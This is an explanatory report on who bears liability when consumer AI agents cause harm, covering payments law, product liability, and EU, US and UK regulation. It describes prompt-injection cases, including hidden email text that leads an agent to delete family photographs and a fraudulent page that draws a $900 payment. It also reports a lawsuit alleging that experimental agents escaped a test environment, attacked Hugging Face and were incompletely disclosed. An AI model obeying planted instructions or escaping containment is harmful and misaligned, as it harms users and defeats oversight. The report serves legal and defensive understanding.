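The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments. It thought the law was unlikely to change quickly because the Trump administration had signaled that it wanted AI to develop freely. It suggested that the industry write private rules like those of the card networks.

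The paper came out of a symposium whose participants included two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America. The discussion was mostly off the record, so it isn't clear which opinions came from these groups. Participants doubted that many consumers would sue agent makers over small losses, because legal costs are high and online services often require arbitration, which prevents customers from suing as a group. But they thought some conduct could violate existing bans on unfair or deceptive practices, such as an agent secretly favoring merchants that paid its maker.

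The card networks' private rules already protect cardholders beyond what federal law requires, and let them reverse some charges that the law wouldn't. But the networks can change these rules, and they don't cover payments made through other systems. The association worries that agents will choose new systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency like the dollar), because the fees are lower. An agent told to find the cheapest way to pay could give up its user's right to a refund. Wire transfers are also risky. According to Goodwin, state law generally makes the customer bear the loss from an unauthorized wire if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

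### What a signed record proves

Payment companies are working on a narrower problem, which is how to prove what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the user has approved. In the original design, a purchase that the agent makes while the user is away works roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate, such as "one headset, at most $45, by Friday".
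2. The user checks the mandate and signs it with a secret key on their device.
3. The agent finds a headset, and the merchant signs a cart listing the exact product and price.
4. The merchant can check that the cart fits the mandate before it accepts the order.
5. A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A user who is present signs the final cart instead, in a Cart Mandate.

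If anyone changes $45 to $900 after the user has signed a mandate, the signature no longer matches. A matching signature therefore proves that someone with the user's key approved those exact terms. It doesn't prove that the user read them carefully, that the merchant was honest or that a thief hadn't taken over the device. A vague mandate could hurt the user, since a $900 headset fits the instruction "buy a good headset".

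Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records, according to Goodwin. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a digital token in place of the card number, so the bank can tell that an agent is paying.

These systems could prevent many losses if merchants and banks refused payments that didn't match the mandate. But when a bad payment does get through, a signed record doesn't decide who bears the loss. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gave someone access and a limit is fully liable when that person ignores the limit, so a record proving that the user authorized only $45 would not change the bank's liability.

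The record is more useful in a dispute with the agent's maker. Goodwin says the outcome of such a dispute depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It also warns that following the network's rules doesn't protect a company from its customers' claims.

In the headset case there would have been no record, because the fraudster's page accepted ordinary card details. Mandates would help only if the bank could recognize agent payments and required a mandate for each one.

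### The UK and the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first €50, or £35 in the UK, if someone stole or misused their card or login.

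Neither law has an exception like Regulation E's for payments made by someone the customer gave access to. But under both laws, customers can lose their protection if they were grossly negligent with their credentials, whereas in the US carelessness doesn't matter. A European bank could therefore argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent. It could also argue that setting up the agent amounted to consent. Neither law mentions AI agents, so courts would have to decide when these arguments succeed.

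Europe's bigger advantage is that its rules might have stopped the $900 payment. Banks there must require strong customer authentication for most online payments, usually with two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. Each confirmation applies only to a specific amount and payee, so the user would have seen the $900 before it left the account. Exceptions include small payments and payments to some payees outside Europe. The check also fails if the bank sends a code by text message and the agent can read the user's messages. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently.

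European banks also have less freedom to block agents. A licensed payment initiation service can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and the bank may refuse only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access. A company that obtained this license for its agent could demand the kind of access that Citi now denies, but OpenClaw running on someone's laptop has no such license. If a licensed service started an unauthorized payment, the bank would refund the customer first and then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault.

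British credit card issuers are also jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Britain has no equivalent of the American 100-mile limit. The UK's refund scheme for people tricked into sending bank transfers doesn't cover card payments.

In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would require refunds for customers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank. That rule wouldn't help the buyer in the headset case, because the fraudster pretended to be a seller.

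## Who is liable when a defective agent causes harm?

Payments law covers only money that leaves an account, and even then the headset buyer may well have to bear the $900 loss. Someone whose agent deletes files, leaks private mail or causes an injury has to seek compensation from a company that built or supplied part of the agent.

### Three kinds of claim

A user can sue for breach of contract, for negligence or under strict liability, and has to prove something different each time.

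A contract claim requires a promise, a breach and a resulting loss. The promise may come from the company's terms or from the law. In the EU, for example, software sold to consumers must be as secure as they can reasonably expect. But a customer can bring a contract claim only against the company they have a contract with. Someone who pays for a shopping agent usually has no contract with the provider of the model inside it.

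A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, so someone who has no contract with the company can bring one too. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm. In practice, they have to point to a precaution the company skipped, such as a confirmation step before the agent deletes a folder.

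Under strict liability, a company can have to pay for harm caused by a defective agent no matter how careful it was, even if it tested the agent thoroughly. The user has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

Negligence also depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and scholars disagree about how often that is possible with AI. Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. By contrast, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and that published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. Their argument is better for prompt injection, since OpenClaw's developers warn about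 it in their documentation. It is harder to show that a company could have foreseen an agent setting up a dating profile without being asked.

### Which harms count

The kind of harm often matters more than the kind of failure.

| Harm | Example | EU Product Liability Directive | US strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | An agent switches off the heating and someone falls ill | Yes, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
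| Lost data | An agent deletes family photographs | Yes, unless someone also used the files for work | Unsettled |
| Privacy harm | An agent forwards private mail to a stranger | Not by itself | Usually not |
| Purely financial loss | An agent pays a fake $900 import deposit | Not by itself | Usually not |

People whose private data leaks have other legal options. In the EU, they can seek compensation under data protection law. In the US, they tend to combine several legal theories. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that, after hackers obtained names, email addresses and other details of OpenAI users, a California resident accused OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel of violating common-law duties, California law and an implied contract with users.

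A purely financial loss is harder to recover. Negligence law usually excludes it too, with some exceptions, such as for the misleading advice in the Air Canada chatbot case. Otherwise, the consumer has to rely on contract law, and the company has written most of the contract's terms.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. These rules could have applied to privacy and financial losses wherever national law compensated for them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of such losses still have to rely on national rules of proof, which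 vary.

### The new EU rules

The Commission's other 2022 proposal became the Product Liability Directive. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the directive covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that mentions neither software nor lost data. But a product counts as new if a software update substantially modifies it, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after such an update.

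The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer is the company that develops the software, including a provider of an AI system. The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Cybersecurity is part of safety, so a weakness that attackers can exploit may be a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm this behavior causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens any defense based on terms that tell users to check everything the agent does.

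Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make because they aren't concentrating. The Directive gives the example of someone operating machinery, and a user who approves an agent's fiftieth request without reading it is in a similar position.

Under this standard, though, a product isn't defective just because a better one comes out later, so Claude Opus 5's stronger resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prove that Opus 4.5 was defective.

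Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply one needed for safety can be liable. If the owner fails to install an available update, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing.

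The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the user has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand if necessary. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
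- The product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the user only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example. The company can challenge all of these presumptions, but it can't use its terms to limit its liability under the Directive.

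### The deleted photographs

Suppose a family in Belgium starts using a new commercial agent in 2027 to sort its mail and files. A stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to free up space by permanently deleting a folder of family photographs. The agent does so without asking, and the family has no backup.

The Directive covers this kind of loss, though it would not cover any pictures that a parent also used in a photography business. The family can claim the cost of recovering the files, but they can claim for distress only where national law compensates for it. Even if they win, they could receive little more than the cost of data recovery.

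To prove a defect, the family should probably argue that the app let one email cause a permanent deletion without taking the well-known precautions of asking the user or keeping a copy. Arguing that the model obeyed the email would be weaker, because any current model might sometimes do that. The Directive allows a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but prompt injection is too familiar for that defense to work. The app maker also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

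| Party | Can the family sue under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| App maker | Yes. It is liable for defects in the whole product, including components it built in or approved |
| Model provider | Yes, if the model was defective and made the app defective, unless the provider proves that the app's design was to blame |
| Add-on author | Only if a defective add-on, supplied commercially, contributed to the deletion |
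| Platform vendor | Only if the operating system or browser was itself defective |
| Mail service | Probably not, because the harmful email was information and not a defective product |
| Attacker | Not as a manufacturer, but other laws allow a claim if the family can find the attacker |

If the app maker is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the app maker's authorized representative in the EU, if there is one. If the family can't identify any responsible company in the EU, it can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

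An online marketplace faces the same duty only if an average consumer would think the marketplace or a seller under its control was providing the product. An app store that clearly shows an independent developer as the seller will often avoid liability.

The family's position would be much worse with OpenClaw. The project is probably outside the Directive, so the family would have to claim against the provider of the model they chose. The provider sells that model commercially, so the model could be a product in its own right. But the family would have to prove that the model was defective, and couldn't rely on the missing confirmation step in OpenClaw's software.

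### Is software a product in the United States?

US product liability law varies by state, and much of it comes from court decisions. A plaintiff usually claims that the design was defective, that the company failed to warn about a danger, or both.

In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Many other states require proof that a safer, practical design was available. In the photographs example, that design could be an agent that moves files to a trash folder instead of erasing them. A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers the company knew or should have known about. Warnings help US companies more than EU ones, though a warning buried in technical documentation may not be adequate for consumers.

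Lawyers often base several claims on the same facts. The June complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, strict product liability would be unavailable, but the plaintiff could still pursue the negligence claims.

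The clearest ruling on this issue is Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect came from its design, but not where it came from ideas or expressions within the app.

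The judge also let the claims against Google proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her view that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google denied designing or managing any part of the app. This reasoning could make a model provider liable if it helps build someone else's agent, but it applies much less to a provider that only sells access to its model, as Anthropic does to OpenClaw users.

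Garcia is a limited precedent. A trial court issued the ruling at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the mother's factual claims were true. The court refused to allow an immediate appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*), and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

California courts have been more cautious, at least about social media. In a case against Meta and YouTube, the court wouldn't extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But in March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, so negligence may be the more dependable claim for users of AI agents in California.

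California courts will have many more chances to decide whether AI software is a product. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by endorsing suicidal ideas (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In April, a federal court refused to pause a related case about a murder and suicide. In these orders, neither court decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

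### From chatbots to agents

These cases are only indirect precedent for agents because a chatbot typically does harm through a person who reads its words and then acts. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes the disputes this creates. It is hard to prove what caused a suicide because many factors contribute. The article's author also believes the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, which might defeat most claims if courts agree.

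Both defenses are much weaker when an agent deletes photographs. No one has to read anything and make a choice before the files disappear, and a command to erase a folder is hardly an expression of ideas.

But strict product liability in the US generally excludes purely financial losses, under the economic loss rule. The rule mostly doesn't affect the chatbot plaintiffs, who are suing over deaths and psychological injuries, but an agent is more likely to lose its user's money or data. A ruling that agents are products would therefore do little for the headset buyer. It might not help the family with the photographs either, because a court would still have to decide whether deleted files count as damaged property.

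### Section 230, arbitration and liability caps

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It can protect a marketplace from claims over a fraudulent listing, and it would give a skill registry like ClawHub a plausible defense against claims that it published a malicious skill.

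The Section 230 defense is weaker when the complaint is about a company's own design. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused on this basis to dismiss the state's case over TikTok's addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). An agent's maker could argue that an outsider wrote the planted instruction. But the family would be complaining about the app maker's design, which lacked a confirmation step, and the agent's own model produced the tool call that deleted the photographs. No settled line of decisions applies Section 230 to agents, so this is a prediction.

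Even a strong claim may never reach a court, because many online services require users to settle disputes through private arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but its decisions are usually confidential, so successful claims set few precedents for other users.

Arbitration clauses don't cover every dispute. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration over the effects of its cloud deal with OpenAI, though the judge dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

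Liability caps also limit what users can recover. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, would let most subscribers recover only a small fraction of a $900 loss. US courts are generally less willing to enforce such caps for physical injuries than for financial losses. A cap also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as a friend whose private messages the agent leaked.

### Sharing the bill

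Several parties may contribute to the same loss. Suppose recovering the photographs costs $5,000, and a court finds the app maker 50% responsible, the model provider 30%, and the family 20% because the family ignored a security update.

Under the EU Directive, the court could reduce the family's compensation to the equivalent of $4,000. The companies would be jointly liable, so the family could collect the whole amount from either one. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other. However, a small software maker can agree in advance with the company using its component that the company won't seek repayment from it. Such an agreement doesn't affect what the family can claim.

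In a US state without joint liability, the family would have to collect $2,500 from the app maker and $1,500 from the model provider. If the app maker were bankrupt, the family would receive only $1,500. States also differ in how they treat careless users. Most reduce compensation in proportion to the user's fault, and many of these deny it altogether once the user's share reaches about half. A few deny it to any user who was even slightly at fault.

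Defendants have a strong incentive to blame someone else. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued a teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. In another case, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what a mass shooter was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An agent's maker could likewise blame the user for granting too much access and the attacker for writing the message. California's AB 316 only stops the maker from blaming the AI's autonomy.

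A user who knowingly turned off deletion warnings could reasonably receive less compensation. A user who missed one bad request among fifty is much less to blame, because the studies of approval fatigue suggest that most people would have missed it too.

### Proving which part failed

The model provider can argue that the app should have asked the user before deleting the folder, and the app maker can argue that the model should have ignored the email. An expert would need several records to find out what happened.

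| Record | Who is likely to have it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The original email | The family or its mail service | Whether it contained hidden instructions |
| The full text sent to the model | The app maker or model provider, or the user's computer | Whether the app marked the email as untrusted |
| The model's reply | The same parties | Whether the model requested the deletion |
| Settings and approvals at the time | The app | Whether the user had allowed deletions |
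| The commands that ran | The app or operating system | What actually erased the photographs |

If the app's maker hosts the agent, most of this evidence is on company servers. With OpenClaw, much of it is on the user's laptop, where an agent with broad access could delete its own logs along with the photographs.

Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for a log, because the model may respond differently to the same text and the provider may have replaced the model since the incident. Asking the agent to explain itself is also unreliable because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will give a plausible explanation that need not be true. They add that some failures come from how components interact, in which case each component may seem free of defects when examined alone.

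The EU Directive partly avoids this problem. The app maker is liable for the components it built in, so the family can sue it without proving whether the model or the app around it failed. If a law required the product to keep logs and it didn't, the court must presume the product was defective. In the US, the family would generally have to prove each company's role. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can demand a wide range of documents, but usually only after the case survives a motion to dismiss, and arbitration tends to allow less.

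### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, shows how hard it can be to get such records. The case concerns OpenAI's testing of experimental models, not a product that injured a consumer. In July, agents running on these models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

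California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a threat to rights that the public shares. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from the alleged violations and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

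OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The case is at an early stage, and the court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true. A victory for California would not establish that consumer agents are products, or that a user can recover the cost of lost files. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General distinguishes the experimental models from OpenAI's public ones, saying the company builds safeguards into released models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments.

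The dispute over evidence is more relevant to consumers. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power struggled to get records, and a family trying to find out why its photographs disappeared would have far less leverage.

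## What do regulators require of each party?

Courts usually look at an agent only after it has done harm. Regulators can impose duties before that, and the EU's AI Act is the main attempt to do so for AI in general. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the Act divides these duties among three roles:

- A **model provider** develops a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT.
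- A **system provider** supplies the finished AI system. For a consumer agent, this is the app maker.
- A **deployer** is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief uses "deployer" for the company that serves an agent to the public, but the Act uses it for a different party. Reed and colleagues find the Act's wording unhelpful and call that party the "user".

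When a family runs OpenClaw on a laptop with Claude, Anthropic is the model provider and the OpenClaw project is the closest thing to a system provider. Nobody has the deployer's duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that private use is not affected. The exemption is sensible for a family, but the Act doesn't assign the deployer's duties to anyone else.

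### Model providers

Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, none of which makes a model harder to trick. The European Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

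The security duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Their providers must address risks involving cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, including by testing a model as part of a larger system with tools, not only on single questions. Twenty-four providers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused.

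The Code would do little for the buyer of the $900 headset. A systemic risk has to be large enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society, and able to spread widely through products built on the model. One fake import deposit wouldn't qualify, though a trick that worked on millions of shopping agents might. Even then, the Code lets providers decide which safeguards are appropriate. For example, it lists ways to identify agents and monitor incidents but doesn't require any of them.

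Enforcement has barely started. Euronews reported the first enforcement test in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 people. By comparison, METR, a private AI testing organization, employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. METR pays its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, while senior technical roles at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

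Two US states also regulate the largest model developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but an agent buying the wrong product would not be a violation.

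Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these state laws apply based on who the developer is, while the EU classifies each model or system. The state approach avoids some arguments about classification, but it misses capable agents from small developers, such as OpenClaw, which began as one programmer's project.

### Can model providers handle the risk for everyone?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators can't ensure the safety of every agent just by making the few companies that train advanced models responsible for it. A model provider can't anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools, settings and surroundings, so some safety work has to continue after the agent is in use.

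With OpenClaw, for example, Anthropic doesn't decide whether the sandbox is on or which skills the user installs.

Some problems are easier to fix once, in the model, than in every app, so the paper doesn't conclude that model providers should do less. Its examples are models that reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content, and vulnerability to prompt injection seems to be a similar problem. App makers still have to manage the remaining risk, often without knowing enough about the model. The Act requires model providers to give them some documentation, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this documentation is too general to help app makers detect failures or supervise an agent.

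The European Commission doesn't appear to have replied to this argument directly. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which the paper cites, the Commission says that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as a systemic risk.

*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission's view that the Act covers most agents answers that objection. Gardhouse and colleagues share this view, but they object that coverage doesn't assign each duty to someone who can carry it out. Regulating the *model* more strictly because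 of tool use returns the problem to the company that can't see the tools.

The Commission calls its views "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, so it may still change its approach.

### App makers under the AI Act

Two of the Act's rules already apply to ordinary consumer agents. Since February 2025, the Act has banned app makers from supplying agents that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since August 2, 2026, it has also required them to design agents so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Both rules also cover open-source AI, much of which the Act otherwise exempts.

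An agent's owner doesn't need to be told that it is software, but the people it writes to might. If Jack Luo's agent had contacted a possible match in the EU while this rule applied, she should have been able to tell that Luo wasn't writing. But the rule wouldn't have required the agent to ask Luo before contacting her.

The requirements closest to security are for "high-risk" systems, and the July 2026 amendment postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things:

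- manage its risks throughout its life
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attacks
- design it so that a person can oversee it and stop it
- report serious incidents

An agent that only buys headsets and sorts mail probably isn't high-risk. But under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms won't be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that people can use the system for high-risk purposes.

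This could matter a lot to companies that advertise an agent for "anything", since a small business owner might ask a personal agent to rank job applicants. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that now looks after MCP, gives a similar example, in which a document summarizer may become high-risk once someone connects it to hiring records. The guidelines are still a draft, so app makers can't yet rely on them.

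Even if the high-risk rules did apply, they would fit agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the oversight rule assumes a person can follow what the system is doing and return it to a safe state. A stop button is useful while an agent is deleting files one by one, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

Which regulator enforces these rules depends on whether the same company made the model and the app. If it did, as Google did with Gemini in Chrome, the AI Office supervises both. If a startup builds its agent on Claude, a national authority generally supervises the app and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigation of one bad purchase by that agent could therefore involve two regulators, each with only part of the evidence.

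### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, will probably matter more for most consumer agents. It covers "products with digital elements", which include apps and computer programs, whether or not they are high-risk. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning the app maker.

So far only the reporting duty applies. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms that it began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer has to act when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. Heaton (2026), in *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, describes the steps:

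1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning to the national computer security team where it has its main establishment. The EU's cybersecurity agency receives it at the same time.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a full notification.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within one month for a severe incident.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. That gives households some of the warning that a company would get from its security department.

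It is unclear whether prompt injection starts the 24-hour clock. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If criminals were using planted text to make a shopping agent pay them, its maker would have trouble arguing that the missing confirmation step wasn't a weakness. A commercial app maker that closed reports showing only prompt injection, as OpenClaw's developers do, could be taking a legal risk.

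Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027. Depending on the product's risks, the manufacturer will have to:

- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- ship it with secure default settings
- protect stored data, for example by encrypting it
- limit the ways an attacker can get in
- provide free security updates, normally for at least five years and, where suitable, automatically

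The rule on defaults is the most promising of these for consumers, because it protects them even if they never open the settings. A company that sold an agent with OpenClaw's current defaults would have to justify the missing sandbox and the unencrypted passwords. Arguing that an agent needs broad access to be useful would be a weak justification, because the user could still grant that access later.

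The law's design rules generally won't apply to a product already on the market before December 2027 unless its maker substantially modifies it. The law also has no rule that an agent must ask before it pays, so regulators would have to derive one from the general requirements. The part of the law that sets fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, isn't in effect yet.

An agent that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, since Heaton explains that the Act doesn't cover online services as such. It does cover an installed app, including any remote processing that the app's maker designed and that the app needs to work. The servers behind an Anthropic desktop app would probably be covered as part of that app, but Claude's servers probably wouldn't count as part of another company's agent merely because the user had connected the two.

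*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection law, the Data Act and the Digital Services Act among the other EU rules that can apply to agent makers at the same time. The Product Liability Directive sets separate rules on compensation.

### App makers outside the EU

The US has no comparable federal law on the security of consumer software, and NIST's standards are voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has long used this power against companies with poor security.

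The FTC's case against Zoom is a useful precedent for agents. The FTC alleged that in 2018 Zoom secretly installed software on Macs to bypass a safeguard in the Safari browser that would have asked users before opening the Zoom app. The company settled in 2020 and had to set up a security program, but it paid no fine. An app maker that secretly bypassed a browser's payment confirmation would risk the same complaint. The FTC would have a harder case against one that never built a confirmation step, because it would have to show that leaving the step out was unfair.

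China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They cover matters such as content, training data and personal information. Lawmakers wrote them with chatbots in mind, so they are a poor guide to what an agent may do with someone's computer or bank card.

### Platform vendors, add-on authors and host services

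The AI Act has no separate role for a company that supplies only the operating system or browser on which an agent runs, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers these companies. It classes operating systems, browsers and password managers as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. From December 2027, a browser that lets an agent use a saved card will need secure defaults. The Digital Markets Act also requires Apple and Google to give rivals access, although the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this law doesn't clearly categorize AI agents.

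Add-on authors have even fewer duties. Gardhouse and colleagues call the makers of agents' tools perhaps the "thorniest" part of the problem, because they are usually neither model providers nor system providers. The AI Act relies mainly on contracts between these toolmakers and the makers of high-risk systems. That may work when a bank buys a tool from a software company, but not when someone downloads a stranger's skill from ClawHub, because there is no contract and usually no high-risk system. If the author sells the skill as software, the Cyber Resilience Act will apply, and it may be the only EU security law that does.

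Shops and other host services already have to obey consumer law, which forbids misleading people. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that EU law protects consumers, but not the agents that act for them, from manipulative website designs. For example, a headset listing might contain text that is invisible to the buyer but meant to fool the buyer's agent.

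On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace part of this law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread violations. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the proposal addresses. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

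### Companies and public bodies that use agents

Much of the guidance written specifically for agents addresses organizations that use them.

**Singapore** published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organizations limit in advance what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. This is good advice, and more specific to agents than anything in the AI Act. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain responsible for their agents under Singapore's ordinary laws. A household could follow the first two recommendations but has nobody to do the monitoring.

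**The UK** relies on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible for what its agent tells customers or does to them, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance doesn't create new duties, but breaking the consumer law behind it can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The first cases the authority opened under its new powers, in November 2025, were about online pricing, not agents.

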